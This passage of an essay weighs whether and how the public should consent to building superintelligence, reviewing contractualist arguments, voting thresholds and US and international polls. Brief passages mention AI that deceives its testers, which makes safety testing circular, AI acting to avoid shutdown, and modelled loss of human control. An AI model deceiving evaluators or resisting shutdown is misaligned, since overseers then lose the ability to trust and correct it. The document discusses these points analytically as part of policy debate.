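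Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares developing advanced AI to a taxi ride. The driver offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström admits that the benefit is far too small for a fair comparison, but the driver does at least ask the passengers. If two of three passengers said yes, the third could still insist on getting out first, but nobody can opt out of the risk from a superintelligence.

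### What each person could accept

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if any principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. On this view, called contractualism, people may object only on their own behalf, so small benefits to a million people can't add up to outweigh one person's death.

Risk is a difficult problem for contractualism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism gives the example of Bob, who benefits from cars all his life until a careful driver kills him. If we judge after the accident, Bob can reject any principle that permits driving, and similar objections would rule out almost every useful activity. Scanlon judged cases after the fact in his 1998 book, but he and most other contractualists now judge them at least partly in advance. Before the accident, Bob faces a very small risk and can expect large benefits,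 so he can't reasonably object.

Some people who voted no would lose their objection to the launch in the same way, because each has a 90% chance of a much better life. But their risk is much larger than Bob's. An American's chance of dying in a road accident is roughly 1% over a lifetime, and the launch imposes ten times that risk at once. Not everyone wants the benefits. The encyclopedia also describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants nothing from modern life and dies when debris falls from a passing aircraft. Jeb plausibly still gains from a general rule that lets people live as they choose and impose small risks on one another, such as falling debris, but this argument is much less plausible for a 10% chance of killing everyone.

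Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, bases a similar answer on fair exchange. Drivers may expose one another to danger because the risk is mutual and the whole system works to each driver's advantage. Someone who voted against accepting the risk from machine intelligence has no comparable danger to impose in return, so the benefits alone would have to make the exchange fair.

People also differ in how much risk they will accept. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, argues that some people could reasonably reject any risk threshold that ignores these differences. Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction in return for advanced AI and calls this figure his "Faust parameter". If a majority voted to accept a 10% chance, Aaronson would presumably vote no but still be bound by the result.

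Contractualism doesn't automatically favour the people who voted no. A patient with a year to live could say that refusing the launch means near-certain death for her, while allowing it gives everyone else only a 10% chance of death. If we compare individual complaints before the outcome is known, hers looks stronger. One answer is that her disease would kill her, whereas voters would be imposing the risk of the launch on everyone else. Scanlon thinks we must prevent something very bad from happening to someone if the sacrifice is slight or moderate. But a 10% chance of everyone's death is a much larger sacrifice, so he would probably not require the launch for her sake.

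Giving every person a veto would avoid imposing the risk on anyone who refused it, but it would block almost everything. If one voter in a million worldwide objected, there would be 5,000 vetoes. Häggström cites Hansson's point that anything less than a veto isn't really informed consent, because people can't opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective democratic consent, given by well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström criticizes Bostrom's essay on timing for not mentioning consent and asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

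That seems about right. A worldwide yes vote would give the launch much more legitimacy than a lab's decision could, but the 45% would still have a serious complaint. The vote also wouldn't give permission for further launches. Häggström warns that a risk which looks acceptable for one model adds up over many. After seven launches with a 10% risk each, the chance that humanity had survived would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

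### Why old and young voters may disagree

Bostrom calculates that if the only choice is between launching now and never launching, people of almost any age should choose to launch. Someone with eight years left to live should accept a risk of up to 99%, and someone with sixty years left a risk of up to 96%. The two disagree about when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but some people will die before it arrives.

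Suppose safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, so that waiting a year lowers it from 10% to 9%. A voter who wants only to stay alive should wait if that one-point reduction is larger than the chance of dying during the year from something superintelligence would have prevented.

| Voter | Approximate chance of dying within the year | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% | Wait |
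| Average person in the world | 0.76% | Wait, by a small margin |
| 80-year-old in a rich country | 5% | Launch now |
| Patient with even odds of surviving the year | 50% | Launch now |

The average comes from Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, but his models don't use that figure. They give everybody a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which fits an average of 40 more years of life but would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. They therefore overstate the deaths during a short wait by a factor of roughly three. With a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year, launching at once is best under his formula, but with the actual death rate, waiting is better at first.

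Bostrom argues that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain, so they should want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable. If we give extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, the best launch date is earlier. A majority that voted to wait could therefore also be imposing its choice on a particularly vulnerable minority.

Bostrom doesn't predict that people will vote this way. An old woman may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, and a young man may want to hurry because his mother is ill. People may also disagree about how large the risk is. Häggström doubts that most people would value living to 1,000 highly enough to accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe. If he is right, Bostrom's arithmetic is a poor guide to what most people would consent to, even if it is correct about how many years they would gain.

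### Voting away the vote

Suppose the launch goes well and nobody dies, but the same ballot also gave the system authority over society that people can't take back.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society should generally let individuals make their own choices, even bad ones, out of regard for their liberty. But he would not enforce a contract in which someone sold himself into slavery. The principle of freedom, he wrote, can't require that a person be "free not to be free". Someone who sells himself gives up all later use of his freedom, and that freedom was the reason for not interfering with his choices.

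Many democrats think that a people can't legitimately vote away its power to vote. Abolishing later votes takes away the losers' chance of winning next time, which is their main reason to accept the result. In March 1933, Germany's parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws. The measure passed with the required two-thirds majority, though the Communist deputies were in custody or in hiding. Germany later adopted a version of this view in its 1949 constitution, which protects its basic democratic principles from amendment by any majority.

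The case against letting a majority vote to hand over control to machines is stronger than Mill's case against letting people sell themselves into slavery, because the majority would give up other people's freedom as well as its own. Robert Nozick disagreed with Mill and thought a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery, but even his view wouldn't allow 55% of the population to sell the other 45%.

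It is also doubtful whether the 55% could give informed consent. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) considers whether a sophisticated AI process could replace voting. It argues that people can't commit themselves to something they don't understand, but concedes that political legitimacy depends partly on good results. Supporters of handing over control could use that concession, though voters would have to judge the results in advance.

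The best reply is that every constitution binds people who never agreed to it. No living American voted for the US Constitution, and changing it normally takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. Thomas Jefferson thought the living shouldn't have to obey the dead, and suggested in 1789 that every constitution expire after 19 years. James Madison replied that frequent expiry would cause disorder, and that later generations also inherit benefits from earlier ones. Lasting rules can also make self-government easier, because people can't hold an election until they have settled how to count the votes.

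So binding one's successors can't be wrong in itself. But Americans can amend their constitution, and it would lose its force if they all stopped obeying it, because it depends on human judges, officials and soldiers. People who had handed power to a far more capable machine might be unable to take that power back, even if they all wanted to. This objection applies fully to Alexander's last version, in which an AI arranges the world as it sees fit. It applies much less to an elected AI president, or to an authority that expires on a fixed date, if people could enforce that date.

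A majority that votes to build superintelligence might also be handing over power. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, expects superintelligence to end liberal democracy by default, so that people would keep their freedoms only if whoever controlled it let them. Dickens would like the public to vote on whether companies may build it, but doesn't want a majority to direct a single superintelligence on everyone's behalf. These positions are compatible, because a majority can forbid a dangerous project without claiming the right to use a machine to run everyone's life.

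### Who gets a vote

The all-affected principle would include every country in the vote, but a proposal could win a worldwide count despite widespread opposition. China and India have about 35% of the world's people. If 90% of their voters said yes, the proposal could get 55% of the worldwide vote even if nearly two thirds of voters everywhere else said no. Christiano might say that humanity isn't yet enough of a common world for that result to bind the others. But giving every country a veto would let a few thousand voters in the smallest one decide for everybody, and a vote in one country alone would be worse, because a launch there would put everyone at risk.

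Children would probably have no vote, though people under 18 are about 30% of the world's population. If every adult voted and 55% said yes, the yes voters would be less than 40% of humanity. That wouldn't meet Häggström's demand for a solid majority of the world's population, if we take it literally. Children also have the most years ahead of them, and most are healthy, so on the arithmetic above they would usually gain from waiting. Parents could cast extra votes for them, and many would try to do so honestly. But Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that even if a man could give away his own liberty, he couldn't give away his children's. A parent's vote may fairly represent a child on risk, but it is a weak basis for permanently giving up the vote the child would have had as an adult.

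Future people can't vote, and counting them changes the result. Häggström cites an earlier estimate of Bostrom's, which he calls conservative, that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. A 10% chance of losing all of them would mean 10¹⁵ lives lost on average, over 100,000 times the present population. Bostrom once wrote that cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Häggström strongly objects to Bostrom's decision to leave future generations out of his 2026 essay and for later work. But he now prefers to argue from the danger to people alive today, because the larger numbers are controversial and he thinks the case doesn't need them.

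Contractualists have the opposite difficulty. If a power plant will leak radiation in a century, the people it harms can object, and we can take their objection into account now. But if the launch kills everyone, there will be no future people to object. If it succeeds and the machine keeps its authority, billions of people will be born with no say in who rules them. Contractualism might therefore give future people a stronger complaint against a comfortable handover than against extinction. That is hard to believe, and suggests that the theory misses part of what would be bad about extinction.

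Dickens points out that animals, and perhaps digital minds, are also outside the electorate. Liberal societies have done little to protect beings who can't assert their own rights, and a vote among humans wouldn't change that. Scanlon suggests that we could imagine trustees objecting on animals' behalf. A legislature could appoint actual trustees, for future people as well as animals. These trustees could make sure voters heard about the interests they represent, but it isn't obvious how many votes they should have.

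### How large a majority

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which voting rule a self-interested person would choose before knowing what proposals would come up. Such a person faces two costs. One is the harm from decisions that other people make against the person's wishes. It falls as the required majority rises, and disappears if everyone must agree. The other is the time and effort of reaching agreement. This cost rises with the required majority, and rises steeply near unanimity because the last few people can demand a high price for their consent. If k is the share of voters who must agree, the best rule is the one that makes

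harm from losing(k) + cost of agreeing(k)

as small as possible. Nothing makes this total smallest at exactly one half. For minor matters a low threshold may be best, because losing costs little. Where losing could cost people their lives, they should be willing to put up with a great deal of bargaining to avoid it, so the best threshold is much higher and may approach unanimity.

But blocking a good proposal can also do harm. The political scientist Douglas Rae showed in 1969 that simple majority rule gives people the best chance of getting their way if they are equally likely to be on either side of a question and consider an unwanted change no worse than an unwanted delay. Those who want a higher threshold for launching therefore need a reason to consider an unwanted launch worse than an unwanted delay.

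Suppose that, on average, a launch wrongs each opponent w times as much as a refusal wrongs each supporter. If s is the share who vote yes, the supporters' claims outweigh the opponents' when

s > w / (1 + w)

A majority of 55% is then enough only if w is below about 1.2. The threshold rises to two thirds if w is 2 and to 90% if w is 9. Scanlon wouldn't accept this calculation, because it adds up complaints, and nobody can measure w precisely. But if the public can vote again in a few years, most supporters who lose the vote lose only some time, while opponents who lose may lose everything, so two thirds looks like a minimum. The dying patient is the hardest case for this view, because she may lose as much from a few years' delay as anyone could lose from the launch.

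A higher threshold works less well for a permanent handover of control. Fewer people would lose their vote against their will, but 90% of voters would still have no right to give away the votes of the other 10%, or of people not yet born.

### The value of waiting

If the public can reverse a refusal, it can also act on what it learns later, an advantage that economists first worked out for land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. An owner who waits can still build after learning that the wilderness was worth less than expected, but an owner who builds cannot restore it after learning that it was worth more. Waiting can therefore be worthwhile even if the current evidence favours building and the owner is not averse to risk.

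Economists call this advantage quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the action is hard to undo, and people can expect to learn something in the meantime.

Suppose the 10% risk reflects ignorance about whether the system is safe or certain to kill everyone. Suppose also that another year of tests would catch a fatal system four times out of five and never reject a safe one. Waiting would then cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 2%, which would save about 656 million lives on average in a population of 8.2 billion. At most 62 million people would die because of the delay, even if superintelligence could have prevented every death in the world. The tests would need to catch only about 8% of fatal systems for the delay to save more lives than it lost.

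They might not catch even that many. Häggström argues that safety testing becomes circular once a model can deceive its testers, because the testers can trust the results only if they already trust the model. If nobody expects to learn anything useful by waiting, delay has no quasi-option value. It may still help, depending on how well researchers can use the time to make the system safer.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI lab that divides its computing power among customers, stronger models and safety research. In one scenario, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. If the lab does only safety research at first and then catches up on development, with no milestone more than a year late, that chance falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The 75% is a forecasting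 group's judgement, and the 8% assumes that safety research is productive enough to meet a minimum level, though nobody has measured its productivity. If it falls below that level, the same delay protects people less. Existing models also remain dangerous during a pause.

Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is probably after a lab has built a system capable enough to be dangerous but before it releases the system widely, and he would hurry up to that point. During the pause, researchers could study the system itself, and might make rapid progress for a few months before the easy improvements ran out. This makes sense if the lab can contain the system. But employees have said that the most capable models at two labs are already difficult to contain, so the safest time to pause may come earlier.

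Waiting can also last too long. Bostrom worries that if the people in charge are never very old or very ill, they may always prefer to wait, and their successors may postpone the date again when it arrives. Each delay could look reasonable while 62 million people died every year. Voters who choose to wait could reduce this danger by deciding in advance what evidence would change their minds and when to vote again.

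## What people want, and whether deliberation changes it

No country has voted on superintelligence, so opinion polls are the closest evidence of how such a vote might go. Most of the polls that ask about it directly come from the United States. In those polls, Americans consistently want more caution than the labs are showing. Whether they want a ban, a pause or just a slower pace depends a good deal on how pollsters ask the question.

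### Superintelligence and the pace of AI

The Future of Life Institute released one of the most detailed polls, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), with its Statement on Superintelligence. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October. It told them that "superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, that supporters expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks. Respondents also rated a list of possible benefits and risks.

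In a U.S. poll on how superhuman AI should be developed, 30% of respondents said it never should be, and 34% said only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) adds these two groups together to get 64%, which is fair because neither group would let the labs carry on as they are. (The institute donates to Transformer's publisher.) But another 16% were happy for companies to go ahead under current conditions, so half of respondents would allow superhuman AI either now or once somebody has shown that it is safe. The poll therefore supports the Statement's conditional prohibition much better than it supports a permanent ban.

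*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that the same firm polled 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026. This time the firm described superintelligent AI as surpassing people in almost every respect, and gave research, strategy and persuasion as examples. It found that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The second question was about companies and the sample was of voters, not all adults, so the drop from 64% to 58% doesn't mean that opposition fell. Another September poll found 68% support for a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 2026). Hardly any voters have read the bill, so support depends heavily on how a pollster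 summarises it.

Many more polls ask whether AI is moving too fast. For one of the better ones, the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC (AP-NORC) interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, drawing them from a panel recruited by random sampling. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI in the US was developing too quickly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that 27% thought the pace about right and that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

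Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same figure for February. A 2023 Sentience Institute survey is a useful comparison because it also recorded people who weren't sure.

| Poll of US adults | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
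| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | about 1% |

The two 2026 polls agree less than their headlines suggest. Hardly anyone in the AP-NORC poll was unsure, and people who might have been unsure in Pew's poll seem mostly to have answered "about right" or "too slow" in AP-NORC's. Among people in Pew's poll who weren't unsure, 75% thought AI was moving too fast, compared with about 65% in AP-NORC's poll. Opinion may have changed between February and September, but the simpler explanation is that many people had no firm view and chose a moderate answer when they had to give one.

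The gap between the parties also varies by poll. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast". YouGov (2026) had found a much smaller gap around the start of June, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans. President Trump publicly rejected a slowdown in September, which may have moved some Republicans, though two polls by different firms aren't enough to show that.

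### How wording moves the answers

Pollsters find more support for a pause when they ask about it by itself than when they offer alternatives. In the 2025 poll, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until someone proves it safe. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked people to choose one of four options for what AI companies should do. Only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, says in its headline that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Many of the people who tell pollsters they support a pause probably mean that they favour caution in general.

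The 2025 poll contains further evidence of this. While 64% supported a pause, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. At least 37% must therefore have supported both, although a country can't do both at once. They may have meant that either would be better than the present situation, but a lawmaker would still have to choose between them.

The details of the descriptions also matter. When the firm asked about expert-level AI, which would match skilled humans without far exceeding them, 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop it. For superhuman AI, the firm instead listed "ending disease, aging, and death", which 58% considered a good reason and 22% a bad one. People may have wanted less from the more powerful machine, or they may have liked the idea of curing diseases more than that of living forever. Either way, the result is consistent with Häggström's doubt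 that most people would risk catastrophe for a life of 1,000 years.

Two thirds of respondents called human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, but 23% called it a bad reason. The 23% looks like confusion, because it's easy to get lost in a question about whether something is a good or bad reason *not* to do something. A few may have meant that extinction was too unlikely to worry about, but I find it hard to believe that nearly a quarter of Americans meant this.

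More information doesn't always make people more cautious. In 2023 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute asked Americans whether to slow AI down or speed it up, using a short and a more detailed version of the question. According to Sentience Institute, 72% preferred slowing down in both versions, but the share who wanted to speed up rose from 8% to 15% with the detailed one. The extra detail seems to have persuaded some undecided people to favour speeding up, without changing the minds of those who already wanted to slow down.

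In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach to AI, to manage the risks, and a rapid one, to stay ahead of countries like China. About 8 in 10 chose the careful approach. This is stronger evidence because the question included the most popular argument for hurrying. Similarly, 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Mentioning that drawback made people less likely to agree just to be polite.

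### Who people want to decide

Most Americans don't trust the people who currently decide. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. But Americans disagree about who should decide instead.

When respondents to the 2025 poll said who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, national regulatory agencies a close second, independent scientific organisations third and technology companies fourth. About half of respondents favoured international or independent scientific organisations, which counts against the view that the public is demanding a referendum. The result doesn't show support for guardianship either, because people who delegate a decision to scientists may still expect to be able to take it back.

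A September 2026 poll gave a more populist result. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future. The sample of 1,502 registered voters was a decent size, but the poll's sponsor was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry spent heavily to defeat. Few people would choose billionaires over the public on any subject, so the result is better evidence of how people view billionaires than of whether they want to vote on AI.

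Fox News found in December that 28% of voters wanted the tech industry itself to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry came first only because the 61% who wanted government oversight were split among three options. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania offered only federal or state governments in February and March 2026, 52% preferred the federal government, 15% the states, and a third weren't sure (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Many people also lack faith in the politicians who would be in charge. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

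People's answers are clearer on handing decisions to machines. A researcher quoted in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* said that people could accept AI playing some part in decisions, "just not letting it make the final call". Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll that came before its similarly titled September one, found that 81% wanted an AI and a human to read medical scans together, even if the AI were proven more accurate. So far most people say they won't give up control to machines that do better, even in medicine, though supporters of handover often say they will. Patients might feel differently once they had seen the machine's record.

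### Outside the United States

"Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," said Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute in the press release by Hardin for the institute's 2025 poll. He added that the institute had asked. But the poll's 2,000 respondents were all American, and Americans are unusually worried about AI by world standards.

The best international comparison is Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covers 25 countries. Its researchers surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, by phone in most rich countries and face to face in countries such as India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. They asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more excited than concerned, more concerned, or equally both. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 16% more excited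 and 42% equally both.

Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, a level only Italy matched, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The figure was 19% in India and 16% in South Korea. The American share had not fallen by June 2026, when Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 Americans and found 52% more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned.

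Concern about AI does not depend simply on a country's wealth. South Korea is rich but fairly calm, while about half of Brazilians were mainly concerned, a similar share to Australia and Greece. No more than three in ten people were mainly excited in any country surveyed. Rich and poor countries differ more clearly in how much people have heard about AI. About half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard or read a lot about it, compared with only 14% in India and 12% in Kenya.

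Trust in government varies even more. In India, 89% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, as did 74% in Indonesia, compared with 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece. Face-to-face interviews may make people more reluctant to criticise their government, but that could hardly explain the 45-point gap between Indians and Americans. Support for letting "the government" decide therefore means something rather different in India than in the United States. Most of the world's leading labs are in the United States and China, but across the 25 countries a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI and 27% trusted China, compared with 53% for the European Union.

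These answers are a poor guide to a worldwide vote on superintelligence. Pew asked about AI in daily life, and someone could like chatbots but oppose building a machine that outthinks every human. The 25 countries surveyed also didn't include China, the main American rival.

### What a poll can't establish

People can call an issue urgent in a poll without caring much about it. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, nearly 8 in 10 voters called AI regulation extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In the poll for Bores's group four months later, AI came last of 13 issues that voters said they cared about. These results can both be true because people asked whether an issue is urgent think about it while they answer, then return to other worries, such as rent.

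The same gap appears when pollsters ask about worry. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 that 72% of American adults worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life, though 70% wanted an AI regulator like the one for food and drugs. Quinnipiac's September poll found 73% very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Three years of alarming news probably explain some of the difference. But people can express concern when a pollster brings up human survival without worrying about it in everyday life.

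People's answers also change. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, about four months apart. A correlation of 1 between their first and second answers would mean that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the first answer did not help predict the second. The correlation was 0.64 for whether AI's effect on the country would be good or bad, and 0.55 for whether they wanted a data centre nearby.

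Some of the change in people's answers comes from learning, since opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61%. But the totals for AI's effect on the country barely moved, with 42% expecting a negative effect in the first survey and 39% in the second. Many individuals must have changed their answers in opposite directions, so the overall result can be steadier than the opinions behind it. This is fairly reassuring about the direction of public opinion, but it would be rash to treat one person's yes in a survey as consent to anything irreversible.

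A poll also can't show what people would think after hearing the other side. Respondents in the 2025 poll read a few sentences on each kind of AI and couldn't ask anyone about them.

### Would people change their minds if they knew more?

In the 2025 poll, Bryson Gillette scored respondents on 16 questions about what AI could already do. Among high scorers, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of low scorers. The sponsor could reasonably infer that people who understand AI want more caution.

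But the questions included whether AI can deceive humans and whether it can act to avoid being shut down. People who already find AI frightening are more likely to get these right, so the test partly measures fear. Other measures of knowledge show the opposite pattern. Among people who said they had advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people who worked in AI. Pew Research Center (2025) found that in South Korea, 39% of people who had heard a lot about AI were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. People who work with AI or follow it closely may have liked it to begin with. None of these comparisons shows how learning more would change a person's views.

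In three experiments published in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in total, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed randomly chosen groups different news headlines about AI. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but didn't make them less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Reading a headline is very different from deliberating, though.

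The standard method for testing deliberation is the deliberative poll, which James Fishkin developed and now runs at Stanford. Organisers recruit a representative sample, give everyone a questionnaire, and send them briefing material setting out both sides. Participants discuss the issue in small groups with a moderator and question experts who disagree. They then fill in the questionnaire again. In the better studies, a control group also answers the questionnaire twice but doesn't deliberate, so that researchers can separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of events in the news.

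In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues brought together more than 500 registered American voters to discuss five national issues, including immigration and health care, over a long weekend. Compared with the control group, Republicans and Democrats moved much closer together and disliked each other less. This is good evidence that ordinary people respond to arguments even on subjects where they have firm loyalties, though AI was not one of the five issues.

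A smaller British exercise did concern AI. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues ran two citizens' juries of 18 people each, which sat for five days. The jurors compared very accurate AI systems that couldn't explain their decisions with less accurate ones that could. They generally preferred accuracy in two medical cases, but in a recruitment case and a criminal justice case they valued explanations at least as much. They reasoned, sensibly, that a patient mainly wants the right diagnosis, while a rejected job applicant could use an explanation to do better next time.

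With 36 jurors and no control group, the study can't show how far the five days changed anyone's mind. It does show that ordinary people can handle the kind of choice that Dahl thought experts had no special ability to make. The jurors reached different conclusions for different uses of AI. But the organisers could tell them how accurate each system was, and nobody can give a jury a comparable figure for a superintelligence.

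Experts disagree about the risk of an AI catastrophe even after discussing it at length. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them experienced forecasters, spend eight weeks trying to work out why they disagreed. Over that time, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Since well-informed people remained so far apart after eight weeks, a citizens' assembly that meets for a few weekends probably won't agree on the size of the risk. Its members might still agree on what to do without knowing the risk, as legislatures usually have to.

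National and global exercises have been broader but less rigorous. In 2024, during its presidency of the EU Council, Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends to write recommendations on AI in Europe. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, has run Global Dialogues with about a thousand people from dozens of countries in each round. Participants answer questions online, write their own statements and vote on other people's. The dialogues reach countries that pollsters often skip, but they are closer to a survey than to an assembly, because participants don't spend days questioning experts or one another. Neither exercise tested whether deliberation changes people's views on superintelligence.

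Ordinary people seem able to judge trade-offs, at least if someone can describe the options clearly. The evidence on superintelligence itself is thin, because poll respondents were asked about it directly but had little time to think, and the deliberative exercises, which allowed more time, covered easier questions.

### Consultations run by the labs

The labs have also consulted the public, and could do so on a scale that academics can't afford. In a 2023 post, OpenAI promised a democratic decision on the limits and default settings within which users could make their own choices. In the same post, it gave two reasons for building superintelligence and argued that trying to stop it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", so even then it treated the question of whether to build as settled.

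OpenAI's first experiment was a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. It gave $100,000 each to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of collecting public views on how AI should behave. Several teams found that people's views changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, which fits what Annenberg found later. Hélène Landemore, the Yale theorist who argues that varied groups judge well, advised the programme. She says in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support".

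It did have a successor in August 2025, when OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 people with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. They mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't. The effect was small, and OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited about 1,000 Americans to write and vote on rules for a chatbot, in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. Software grouped people who tended to vote alike, and the organisers kept statements that had support across the groups. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written.

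Anthropic then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. This comparison had a proper control, but it tested only the models. Nobody measured whether taking part had changed participants' views.

The method also leaves out the most contested subjects. Participants disagreed over whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so the public's constitution included neither position. Keeping only what most people can accept may be fine for deciding how a chatbot should talk. But people would probably be at least as divided over whether to build superintelligence, and the same process could leave that question out.

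Few traces of the exercise remain in Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle on respecting disability rights that came from this research. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from the model and some outside experts. Landemore complains that the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude had no part in it. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The sample was enormous, but it included only people who already used Claude, and so left out those who refuse to use AI, who are the most likely to object to it.

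Meta's Community Forums came closest to real deliberation. In 2022 the company worked with Fishkin's lab at Stanford to bring nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online groups to discuss harassment in its virtual reality platform. Forums in 2023 and 2024 each had more than 1,000 participants and discussed generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users, how they should handle cultural differences, and what data they should keep. In 2023 most participants accepted chatbots that behave like humans as long as users know what they are talking to. Landemore thinks the forums prove that deliberation can work on a large scale. But she describes them as one-off pilots and doesn't credit them with any particular change to Meta's products.

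Lovely calls such exercises little more than dressed-up "market research", because the companies decide whether and how to use the answers. He also objects that they ask people how they would adjust the technology, not whether it should exist, and this is true of all of them. Even a company with no interest in democracy would have good reason to ask how human its chatbots should sound, or how much they should remember, if it wanted to sell more of them.

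The first point is a little unfair to OpenAI and Anthropic, since both changed something in response. There is also a reasonable case for asking the smaller questions. Hundreds of millions of people already use these chatbots, someone has to decide how they behave, and a company can act on the answers within months. Anthropic's result suggests that public input can also make a model better. A lab could also argue that no company has the authority to hold a vote on whether its competitors may build superintelligence.

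An AI lab has the authority to ask people about its own plans. In November 2026, Lovely asked Dario Amodei whether any public would choose to allow recursive self-improvement if a citizens' assembly or a "Brexit-scale referendum" could decide. A lab that has already interviewed 81,000 people in a week could put that question to a random sample, including people who don't use its products, and publish the answers before its next big training run.

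## Earlier technologies put to a public decision

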